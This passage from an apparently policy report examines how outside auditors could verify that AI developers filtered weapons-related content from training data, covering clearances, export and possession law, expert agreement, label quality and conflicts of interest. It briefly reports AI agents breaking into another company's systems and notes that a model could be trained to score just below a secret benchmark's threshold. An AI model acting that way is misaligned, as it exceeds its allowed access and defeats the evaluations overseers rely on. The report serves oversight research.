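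An outside auditor would most likely count as a contractor, and contractors wait longer. ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's averages for all industry applicants, including the slowest cases.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

For both levels, officials take longer to decide than investigators take to gather the facts. All these numbers may be unreliable. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for action on "significant data reliability issues." Even so, the waits are clearly too long for an auditor to start the process only when a developer announces a new model. Requiring clearances would therefore mean keeping a pool of cleared auditors ready,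 which would narrow the choice of auditor for any one job.

### The argument that auditors must be cleared

The case for requiring clearances has three steps:

1. To judge whether a filter removed the dangerous text, an auditor must know what is dangerous.
2. That knowledge is classified.
3. Only cleared people may hold classified knowledge.

If all three are true, an uncleared auditor cannot do the job. Each is true in some cases, but much depends on whether knowing what is dangerous means recognising a subject or knowing which details within it would work. Suppose two web pages give different accounts of how part of a nuclear weapon is made. An uncleared physicist can see that both are about weapon design and that the filter should have removed them. Only someone who knows the real design can tell which account is right.

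Filters such as the one in *Deep Ignorance* remove documents by subject, so an auditor who can recognise the subject can check whether the filter worked. Similarly, the Department of Energy's booklet helps officials spot subjects that may be secret without telling them what the secrets are. An auditor needs deeper knowledge to decide whether a missed document matters, or whether the developer chose the right subjects to filter.

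Much of that deeper knowledge is classified for nuclear weapons, with good reason. Weapon fuel is hard to make, and the Department of Energy's booklet explains that withholding the efficient methods may discourage a would-be proliferator. But the department has declassified some of this knowledge, including all information on the design and operation of commercial and research reactors, so an uncleared nuclear engineer could judge whether a filter had wrongly removed ordinary reactor physics.

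A clearance also limits what its holder can report. According to the booklet, when US experts analyse a foreign nuclear programme, "a simple statement on the viability of the design" can be enough to reveal Restricted Data. An auditor with Q access could presumably do the same by telling a developer that one removed page was accurate and another was nonsense. The auditor could therefore know which missed documents were dangerous but be unable to identify them to the people who could remove them.

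The argument is only partly right about past and present state weapons programmes. Historians and former officials have published a good deal about old programmes, but intelligence agencies keep secret much of what they know about current ones, including what a particular group is trying to build and which step has defeated it. Those details bear directly on uplift. A cleared adviser who knew that a hostile group lacked one technique could tell a developer to give that subject priority in filtering. An auditor who only had to check that the filter removed the subject would not need to know why it was on the list.

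The argument is weakest for openly published biology, chemistry and cyber security. The mousepox paper appeared in a scientific journal, and most of the experts who could judge its significance were university virologists. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from published papers, without classified sources. Much the same is true of chemistry when the methods appear in old journals and patents. In cyber security, anyone with the right skills can study a published flaw in a widely used program. Governments hold secrets in all these fields, such as software flaws they have not disclosed, but a corpus of public text would contain those only after a leak or an independent discovery.

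The rule that only cleared people may hold secret knowledge applies mainly to knowledge that comes from the government. A biologist who works out from public papers that a technique is dangerous has not received a secret, so she doesn't need a clearance to think about it. Restricted Data is the exception, at least formally, because the statute covers nuclear weapons information whatever its origin.

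The argument therefore supports having a small cleared team for nuclear weapons design, and perhaps a cleared adviser on threats, but not requiring a clearance for everyone who checks a filter. That requirement would exclude most of the virologists, chemists and security researchers who know the open literature, and these experts are already scarce.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader version of the requirement on different grounds. The paper compares nine systems of auditing, including those for aviation safety, medical software, company accounts and the cyber security of nuclear plants, to find out when governments do the auditing themselves. Government bodies tended to be more involved where risks were high and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and the audit exposed sensitive information. For advanced AI, the paper suggests that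 policymakers require clearances for "gray- and white-box audits of highly capable AI models", meaning audits with partial or full access to a model's inner workings, because an audit that finds a model's weaknesses may also reveal how to misuse it.

Their reasoning fits the removed set well, but their categories do not. They class data audits as governance audits, which they consider suitable for private firms because these audits rarely involve information that would harm the public if it leaked. An audit of hazardous-data filtering does involve such information. Under their scheme, someone studying the model's weights would need a clearance, but someone reading the weapons-related text removed from its training data might not.

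The study also describes what governments do, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits worked. They rated how sensitive an audit's information was by how governments classify the relevant documents, so it is not very surprising that governments keep the auditing of classified matters to themselves. This doesn't show that cleared auditors audit them better.

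### What a clearance shows about a person

A clearance is a judgement about reliability. DCSA says vetting is meant to protect the "integrity and trustworthiness" of the workforce. US adjudicators assess applicants under thirteen headings, including foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. None of the headings covers technical skill, so a person with Q access may know nothing about virology or machine learning. The process also does not establish independence from an AI developer, so a consultant who earned most of their income from one company could pass easily and still be a bad choice to audit it.

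A clearance is some evidence of reliability. It shows that investigators looked for common warning signs and found none serious enough to refuse clearance, and that the person faces legal penalties for disclosing secrets. But vetting has failed, sometimes with people central to weapons work. British officials cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs for atomic research, and he later joined the American bomb project. In 1950 he confessed to giving its secrets to the Soviet Union.

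The 2001 anthrax letters are a harder case. Somebody posted anthrax spores to media offices and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. In February 2010 the Justice Department announced its conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the army's biodefence laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. If the conclusion is right, the attacker was a government expert who used the knowledge and authorised access his job gave him. Someone with a similar background would look like an ideal auditor of a removed set.

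The conclusion may be wrong. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), so no court tried the case. The Justice Department claimed in its summary that investigators had "conclusively determined" that the spores came from a batch Ivins had created and maintained, as quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the investigation's science, but the department closed the case before the review was finished.

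The reviewers agreed with the FBI about the strain of anthrax. However, the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that they decided the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) quotes David Relman, the committee's vice chair, as saying that the evidence supported a link to the flask but "did not definitively demonstrate" one. The review did not clear Ivins, since it covered only the science and the FBI also relied on ordinary detective work.

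The case is therefore some evidence, though not proof, that a trusted specialist can turn to violence, but it does not show how often this happens. DCSA has about 984,000 people from industry alone enrolled in continuous vetting, and a few betrayals among so many are compatible with vetting that works quite well. Measuring the value of vetting would require comparing the rate of betrayal with the rate among similar people who had the same access but no vetting, and governments do not run that experiment. A developer can reasonably infer that a clearance lowers the risk from an auditor by an unknown amount, and should still limit how much hazardous text any one auditor can see or take away.

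### What secrecy costs

A secret audit gives the public a verdict without the reasons for it. This can happen with the US government's tests of AI models. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from across the government can take part through a joint taskforce. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

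These agreements are useful precedents for an auditor because they show that developers will let cleared officials examine unreleased systems. But they cover what a finished model can do, and neither account of them mentions training data.

On 2 June, President Trump then signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which made part of the process formally secret. It told officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

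The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, although the order does not spell it out. A test of hacking ability may use real flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to attackers. If developers knew the exact tasks and threshold, they could train a model to score just below it. Foreign governments could also learn from the tasks which abilities worry the NSA most. Stein and colleagues add that sensitive test results might end up in the training data of later models, and a promise of confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to hand over a model without its safeguards.

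Most of those reasons apply much more to the test questions and scoring than to the rules of the process. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, but not the voluntary framework for working with developers. The White House finalised that framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House to publish the framework. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing which companies took part, how long a review lasted, or what kinds of finding would lead officials to ask for changes.

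Secrecy can also create a security problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also says participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data. If officials collected the removed data sets from several developers in one classified archive, they would protect each set from casual readers but give a capable spy a much more valuable target.

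Other critics want outsiders involved without making the tests public. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

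A centre of this kind could plausibly check the nuclear part of a filter, because it could hold both secret knowledge and a copy of the relevant documents in one approved building. But the centres in Liu's proposal work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they were supposed to check.

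## Legal permission to see and hold the material without a clearance

Since most of a removed set is unclassified, an auditor rarely needs the government's permission to read it, but does need the developer's. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how narrow that permission can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

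An auditor who has the developer's consent can still break the law by reading, keeping or passing on unclassified text. The risk depends on the auditor's nationality and purpose, and on the country where the work takes place.

### Export controls

Governments restrict the export of goods that could help make weapons, and usually the know-how behind them. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the main system, the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department has separate rules for military items, as does the Department of Energy for civil nuclear technology. The Commerce Department's rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The department's control list includes dangerous pathogens, toxins and the ingredients of nerve agents, along with the technology for producing many of them.

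US law treats releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Letting the person read a screen can be enough. The Commerce Department considers it an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Permanent residents of the United States and refugees are exempt. The State Department's version is stricter because it counts every citizenship the person has ever held.

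These rules have a large exclusion for public information. The Commerce Department does not control unclassified technology once somebody has published it, meaning made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. A page on an open website qualifies, and so does a paper in a journal that anyone may subscribe to. The other two departments have similar exclusions.

Suppose a British virologist on a temporary visa joins an audit at a developer's office in San Francisco and reads a sample of removed documents, all journal papers and web pages. The developer needs no export licence to show her these, however dangerous they are, because the exclusion depends on whether the public could get the text. It probably also covers a page that its owner made public and later deleted, but it does not cover a leaked classified file.

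On the second day, the virologist asks for the developer's expert annotations. These are unpublished comments that the developer paid biologists to write on the documents used to train its classifier. Most of them raise no legal problem. For example, a note saying that a paper concerns an animal virus and should be removed contains nothing anyone would need to produce the virus. But if an annotator corrected a published method for making a listed toxin and explained why the printed version fails, that note could be controlled technology, and showing it to the virologist would then be an export to the United Kingdom. The developer would have to find the relevant entry on the control list, check whether it requires a licence for that country, and get any required licence before showing her the note, though an American colleague could read it immediately.

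The published papers therefore cause little legal trouble. The unpublished commentary is harder to share legally, but an auditor needs it to find out what the developer was trying to remove. The developer could separate the plain labels from the technical explanations, show the labels to the whole team, and limit the explanations to US citizens and permanent residents until a licence arrives. A wilful breach of the rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the Commerce Department can fine a company even for an accidental one.

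### Offences of intent and possession

Some criminal laws apply to weapons information whether or not it is public. For example, a US law passed in 1999, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), prohibits teaching people how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. A person commits the offence only if they intend someone to use the information in a federal crime of violence, or know that the recipient intends to. Reading or possessing the information is not an offence under this law.

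An honest auditor faces little risk under this law, even when passing a sample to a colleague for a second opinion. For the same reason, the law gives the developer weak protection. An auditor who carelessly leaves a laptop full of removed documents on a train has not committed this offence, so the developer has to prevent carelessness by other means.

British law is much broader. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism and, since 2019, to view it over the internet. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, limited the section to information that is useful to terrorists by its nature, not everyday information they might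 use. A manual for making a weapon clearly qualifies, but a specialist virology paper might not, since its ordinary readers are virologists.

Section 58 has a defence of reasonable excuse. The Act's examples include academic research, journalism, and not knowing what the document contained. Auditing is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. Once a defendant produces enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

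An auditor examining a removed set at a developer's London office, under a written agreement that describes the task, would very likely have a reasonable excuse. But the auditor could use that defence only after being charged, and could not apply for it in advance. A university researcher could also rely on the wording of the Act, while a commercial auditor doing the same work would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning applied. The excuse would be weaker for a copy on the auditor's own computer, and weaker still once the audit was over. An auditor in Britain should therefore have a document that states the purpose of the work, and should avoid holding anything the work does not require.

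In the United States, the Espionage Act makes it a crime for someone who has national defence documents without authority to wilfully keep them instead of handing them to an official entitled to receive them. Prosecutors have mostly used this against officials and contractors who took the documents, not members of the public who read leaked copies. Still, an auditor who recognises a leaked file in a corpus has no good reason to save it as evidence. It would be safer to stop reading, record where the file is without copying its contents, and let the developer's lawyers contact the government.

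### Treaties and pathogens

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish their findings, may also inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The Report considers the risk greatest for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Partly for this reason, researchers often study harmless tasks instead, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

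This warning applies less to a data audit. The treaties bind governments, which enforce them on individuals through national laws. In the United States, those laws mainly cover making, acquiring, keeping or using a weapon, and helping somebody else to do so. An uplift study on a real weapons task would have people practise part of the process. An auditor who reads a document and decides whether a filter should have removed it doesn't practise any of it, although one who tried out a missed document's instructions in a laboratory might.

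American law treats dangerous pathogens very differently from text about them. Under rules that Congress tightened after the anthrax letters of 2001, a laboratory that holds any of the listed organisms and toxins, called select agents, must register with the government. Everyone with access to them needs individual approval, which follows an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI looks for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and continue to monitor it.

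The rules apply to organisms, toxins and some genetic material, but not to writing. Someone the FBI has denied access to these materials may still read any published paper about them and, as far as these rules are concerned, audit a removed set.

This makes sense for published science, because nobody can recall a journal article from thousands of libraries and lock it up like a laboratory's vials. A removed set is different, because one company may hold the only copy of that selection and could control access to it much as a laboratory controls access to a freezer. The tiers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would put some new biological data under similar controls. For now, a developer could not simply adopt the select agent checks for its auditors, because the FBI carries them out for people who need access to the agents themselves.

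### What the audit laws require

California has enacted two laws specifically for AI auditors, members of Congress have proposed another, and the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. All four focus more on an auditor's independence than on dangerous material.

| Text | Expertise | Limits on handling material | Protection for the auditor |
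|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | "Sufficient technical expertise" | Lapses in cybersecurity count against an auditor's official designation | None |
| FRONTIER Act, annual compliance audit (proposed) | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety | The developer may forbid notes, copies and removal, and may require work on its premises | None |
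| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | Technical qualifications that a federal official reviews before granting a licence | The developer may set narrow limits to protect business secrets | Immunity from some claims for loss |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Knowledge of the particular risk and skill in testing models | Sound information security and a promise to protect commercial secrets | For some outside testers, a promise by the developer not to retaliate |

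Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. An organisation may redact its reports to the state to protect public safety or national security if it keeps the full version for five years. The law does not address security clearances, how to handle hazardous text, or whether an auditor has any legal defence for possessing it.

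The other Californian law, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to offer or conduct certain AI audits from January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A 2025 version would also have restricted what auditors could disclose. Its exceptions, listed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, included a court-enforceable subpoena and an official inquiry by a state or federal regulator. The digest of the enacted law does not mention the disclosure restriction. Such exceptions suit ordinary business secrets, but an auditor holding weapons-related samples might have to send them to an office that cannot store them safely.

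The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much more detailed. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and by September it had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

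The annual audit would cover a filter only if the developer's framework included it, and the bill does not list training data among the things a framework must cover. Auditors would also need expertise in "the safety of frontier models", so a firm with excellent engineers but no biologist could qualify. The licensed verifiers are better placed because they could subcontract part of the work to specialists, who would have the same confidentiality duties.

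Under the bill, a developer could stop its annual auditor from copying documents on national security or public safety grounds, but the equivalent clause for licensed verifiers mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. To stop a verifier from taking away hazardous web pages, a developer might therefore have to argue that its selection of public pages was a trade secret. The developer could have less power to restrict the verifier than the auditor, even though the verifier has deeper access. Regulations could fix this, since the bill tells officials to write rules for processing sensitive information securely.

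The bill's definition of catastrophic risk would also affect what counts as a failed filter. It excludes information a model gives out if the same information is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A developer could therefore dismiss as irrelevant a document that the filter missed, because the page was still online. This test is weaker than asking whether the document adds hazard, because it ignores whether an attacker would have found the page.

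Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to hold a clearance, excuse them from export controls, or protect them from prosecution. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in connection with outside audits, so a state could not require developers to open their training data or removed sets to auditors.

The EU code of practice treats filtering training data as one possible safety measure. But its provisions for outside evaluators cover testing the model, so a developer could follow them without letting anybody look at the data.

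### Whether auditors need a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would protect only people who follow established best practice, and they want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is held responsible for harm.

The main argument for a safe harbour is that legal risk affects who is willing to do the work. An auditor in London who opens a removed set relies on a defence that no Act of Parliament has spelled out for auditors. A foreign specialist in California relies on the developer's lawyers having classified every annotation correctly. Most such people would probably never face charges, but a careful university or insurer may still refuse the job, leaving it to less careful applicants. A safe harbour could also improve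 behaviour if its conditions required, for example, that the auditor work on the developer's premises and keep no copies.

There are precedents for protecting people who investigate dangerous things in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can generate indecent images of children. Without authorisation, the testers would risk committing an offence. The British approach is closer to what an auditor needs because testers would get permission before they start.

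One objection is that a safe harbour would solve a small problem. The American offence requires a criminal purpose, the British one has an open-ended defence, and published text is already free of export controls. No AI auditor is publicly known to have been prosecuted for reading training data, although this is weak evidence because so few people have done the work. A safe harbour would also be hard to draft. A US state cannot waive federal export law, and Congress cannot protect an auditor from prosecutors in London. A developer's promise not to sue, like the one in the EU code, does not bind prosecutors.

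A more serious worry is that someone who wanted hazardous text could set up as an auditor and claim the protection. The anthrax case shows that a suspect can have impeccable credentials. Protection could also make honest auditors careless. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make a licensed verifier immune from claims for loss when a model it had assessed contributed to a catastrophe. The exception is if someone seriously injured, or the representative of someone killed or seriously injured, could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that negligently approved a useless filter would therefore probably be immune. But a careful verifier accused of unlawfully possessing the removed documents would get no help, because the immunity doesn't cover criminal charges.

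The objections are strong against broad immunity but much weaker against a narrow permission to possess the material. A government could authorise named people to examine a particular set of removed data, at an agreed place and for a fixed period, and leave them fully liable for leaks and negligent work. For export controls, an ordinary licence granted before the audit would serve the same purpose without new law. Legislation would help most with the British possession offence, and Parliament could largely solve that problem by adding authorised auditing to the Act's examples of a reasonable excuse.

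## Who is competent to judge that weapons content was removed

A competent auditor can correctly judge whether a document is the kind the filter was meant to remove, and can use many such judgments to determine whether the developer's claim is true. Competence is separate from clearance, which concerns whether the auditor can be trusted with secrets, and from independence, which concerns the auditor's stake in the result. A retired weapons chemist on a developer's payroll could be competent and cleared without being independent, while an accountant with no AI clients would be independent but unable to tell a dangerous synthesis from a harmless one.

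To judge whether a document contains weapons content, a reader labels it hazardous or harmless, or gives it a score in between. Most documents, such as a cake recipe or a weapons manual, are easy to label. The hard ones fall in what Lewis and colleagues call the penumbra, such as a review article on why a vaccine fails against some strains. To label that article well, a reader must know what someone could do with it and how much of its information they would have found without it.

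### What an auditor needs to know

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside reviewers of a developer's tests have deep expertise in both evaluation and the particular risk. That advice concerns tests of finished models, but an audit of training data needs a wider range of skills.

| Skill | What the auditor uses it for | Who usually has it |
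|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Recognising hazardous text, and telling a workable method from a vague or mistaken one | Virologists, toxicologists, synthetic chemists, nuclear engineers, and offensive security researchers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses |
| Knowledge of how attackers succeed or fail | Judging which missing detail has stopped people before, and so which missed documents matter | Intelligence analysts, weapons inspectors, historians of weapons programmes |
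| Data engineering | Searching hundreds of millions of documents, and confirming from logs that the filter ran on the right files | Engineers who have built training corpora, mostly at AI developers |
| Audit method | Drawing fair samples, testing the developer's evidence, and stating how certain the conclusion is | Statisticians, professional auditors, regulators' inspectors |

Hardly anyone has all four, because people learn them in different workplaces over many years. Even the subject knowledge is too broad for one person. A virologist cannot judge exploit code, and may know little about toxins.

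The second skill, which is easy to overlook, is knowing what kinds of information would-be attackers lack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons failed. Someone who has studied those failures knows what information the group was missing, which a laboratory scientist may never have had reason to consider.

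Gaps in a team's skills lead to predictable mistakes. A virologist who cannot handle large datasets will probably review whatever sample the developer provides. An engineer who knows no virology could confirm that the filter ran on every file but miss that its keyword list omits a whole family of viruses.

### How often experts agree

Experts disagree a good deal about borderline biology. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to rate four real student projects for risk of misuse. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project on a five-point scale, and their ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points. The experts' ratings varied about as much as the students', although a sample this small could hide a modest difference. The experts' estimates of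 the share of all synthetic biology research that could be dangerously misused ranged from 3% to 100%.

The study may overstate how much experts ordinarily disagree. The team chose projects that had raised concern, the student competition that produced them bars the most dangerous work, and the reviewers worked alone and could not question the scientists. But an auditor's experts would face similar conditions, since they would mostly see borderline documents and could not question a web page's author.

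Cyber security specialists did somewhat better. In *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), three specialists rated requests to demonstrate 430 software flaws by how far a correct answer would take an attacker towards a usable attack. Pairs of raters gave the same score on a four-point scale 52.5% of the time, and agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request fell in the safer or the riskier half of the scale.

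The second figure allows a rough estimate of how often one expert is right. Suppose that every request has a correct answer, that each expert finds it with probability *a*, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.824, which gives a ≈ 0.90

A majority vote among three such experts would then be right about 97% of the time:

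a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.97

Both results are optimistic, because experts with similar training probably share some blind spots and so will sometimes agree on the wrong answer.

Saebo and colleagues could partly check the ratings by giving two AI models working demonstrations of the flaws and measuring whether these helped the models build full attacks. With demonstrations from the top of the scale, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27, and the other's from 21 to 26. The ratings were noisy, but they tracked how much a demonstration helped. Biology has no safe equivalent. "You can't test biology end to end", Steph Guerra of RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, because nobody can run a trial in which someone builds a bioweapon. For biological documents, expert opinion is often the only reference available.

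Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to score. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral researchers scored AI answers to 173 dangerous science questions. Their agreement on a single score of overall harm, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.568, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.811 when they scored only whether someone could carry out the instructions, and 0.768 when they scored how much an answer added to public knowledge. They gave the overall score last, after working through both parts, so they seem to have differed mainly over how to weigh the two.

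### Where the filtering studies got their labels

The two main filtering studies did not measure agreement like this. O'Brien and colleagues took their best labels from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of knowledge close to weapons topics. The experts who built WMDP had collected papers on its biology topics, and O'Brien's team treated all those papers as hazardous. The team took most of its harmless examples from a second WMDP collection, of general biology papers. WMDP's makers had used keywords to exclude papers on the hazardous topics from that collection, which probably removed many borderline papers too, so the labels provide little evidence about the cases on which experts disagree.

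To cover ordinary web pages as well as scientific papers, the team had a language model label about 75,000 documents from the training corpus, all of which the keyword list had already flagged. This affects how to read the keyword list's 98% recall. The larger test collection contained 10,809 hazardous documents, of which 1,027 were web documents that the language model had labelled. The keyword list could not miss any of those, because it had selected them. It caught 98.02% of the other 9,782, and adding a perfect score on the web documents gives

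(0.9802 × 9,782 + 1,027) / 10,809 ≈ 0.9821

which is the recall the team reports for the larger collection. The figure is therefore no evidence about hazardous web pages that avoid the listed terms, and those are the missed documents an auditor would most like to find.

Chen and colleagues also relied on WMDP. They had a model write synthetic harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and later used WMDP questions to measure the filter's effect. Both studies thus depend on what WMDP's makers considered hazardous. The Anthropic team did not report in its post how many flagged samples it checked by hand or what expertise the readers had.

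Poor labels also weaken the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Imperfect labels made it less effective, but a developer with enough computing power could recover much of the loss by lowering the threshold, which removes more harmless text. Token classifiers could improve on weak labels, unlike document classifiers, so a developer that filters by document, as both earlier teams did, probably needs good expert labels more.

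### How wrong labels limit an audit

An auditor who scores a filter against flawed labels measures only how well the filter matches those labels. If the labels are wrong for one borderline document in ten, a perfect filter would score 90% on the borderline documents, while a filter that reproduced every labeling mistake would score 100%. There is a real risk that a filter will reproduce these mistakes if the developer trained its classifier on labels from the same source the auditor used.

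Labeling mistakes matter more in the retained set, where hazardous documents are rare. In the earlier illustration, a filter retained 375 million documents, including about 8,200 hazardous ones that it missed. Suppose an expert reads 10,000 of the retained documents at random and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as hazardous. The expert will raise about 100 false alarms, but the sample will contain only about 0.2 hazardous documents on average. Scaled up to the whole retained set, the false alarms would suggest 3.75 million missed documents, more than 450 times the true number.

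A second expert could reread the 100 flagged documents. If the second expert also errs 1% of the time, independently of the first, about one false alarm will remain, still several times the expected number of real finds. But the documents the first expert misjudged are likely to be confusing, so the second will probably misjudge more than one of them. Experts therefore cannot confirm a miss rate far below their own error rate by reading alone.

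### Whether there are enough experts

Most of the evidence for a shortage of qualified evaluators is testimony. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Developers might find a shortage convenient, but people outside the industry have similar concerns. Greene and colleagues think that society may need more skilled reviewers as the life sciences grow. According to The Irish Times, AI companies often use specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio to test their models' biological abilities.

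No known workforce survey has counted the people who could judge weapons-related training data. The total staff or budget of an evaluator or government institute would be a poor substitute for that count, since an organisation with a hundred engineers may employ only two virologists.

The raters in *SciHazard* took an average of 1.47 hours to judge each item, plus 0.62 hours for each round of cross-checking. At that speed, three experts labelling the same 1,000 documents would need about 4,400 hours in total before any cross-checking, or a little over two years of 40-hour weeks for one person. Deciding only whether a document is on the target subject should be much quicker, but an auditor needs the slower judgement for borderline documents.

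A country could have plenty of experts and still have very few who are also cleared, independent and available. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 2,000 people can judge hazardous virology. Of these, 10% hold a suitable clearance, 60% have no financial tie to an AI developer, and 10% could set aside several weeks for an audit. The number who meet every condition is

2,000 × P(cleared) × P(independent, if cleared) × P(available, if cleared and independent)

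| Experts who remain | Conditions unrelated | Cleared experts tied to government posts | Government keeps a reserve of cleared auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the subject | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Also cleared | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Also independent | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| Also available | 12 | about 4 | 54 |

The overall percentages are the same in all three columns. Multiplication gives 12 people, but it assumes a cleared expert is as likely as any other to be independent and available. In the second column, most cleared experts work in government laboratories. Ninety per cent of them have no tie to a developer, but only 2% can leave their posts. In the third column, the government has agreed in advance to release some of them, so 30% are available. Labelling the 1,000 documents would take each person in the third column about two weeks, and each of the four people in the second column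 more than six months.

An audit of openly published virology has little need for security clearances. Without a clearance requirement, 120 of the 200 available experts would qualify if independence from developers were unrelated to availability. The two are probably related, because the specialists who make time for AI work are often the ones whom developers already pay. If only one in five of the available experts were independent, the pool would shrink to 40.

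### When the same specialists advise, label and audit

In a small field, one specialist could advise a developer on what to filter, label the examples for its classifier, and later audit the result. They would then be judging the result by their own idea of what is hazardous and, even if entirely honest, would tend to overlook whatever that idea left out. The problem is worse if the auditor also hopes for next year's labelling contract.

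The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors can confirm a developer's results or supply expertise the developer lacks, and that developers may combine these functions. Both are useful, but a firm that helped design a filter should not also confirm that it works.

Government bodies can have the same problem without any commercial interest. The AI Security Institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so it would be partly judging its own design if it audited a developer that had adopted the paper's pipeline. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear warheads, has already had such a double role. Anthropic writes that the agency helped develop a classifier for nuclear-related prompts and also confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.

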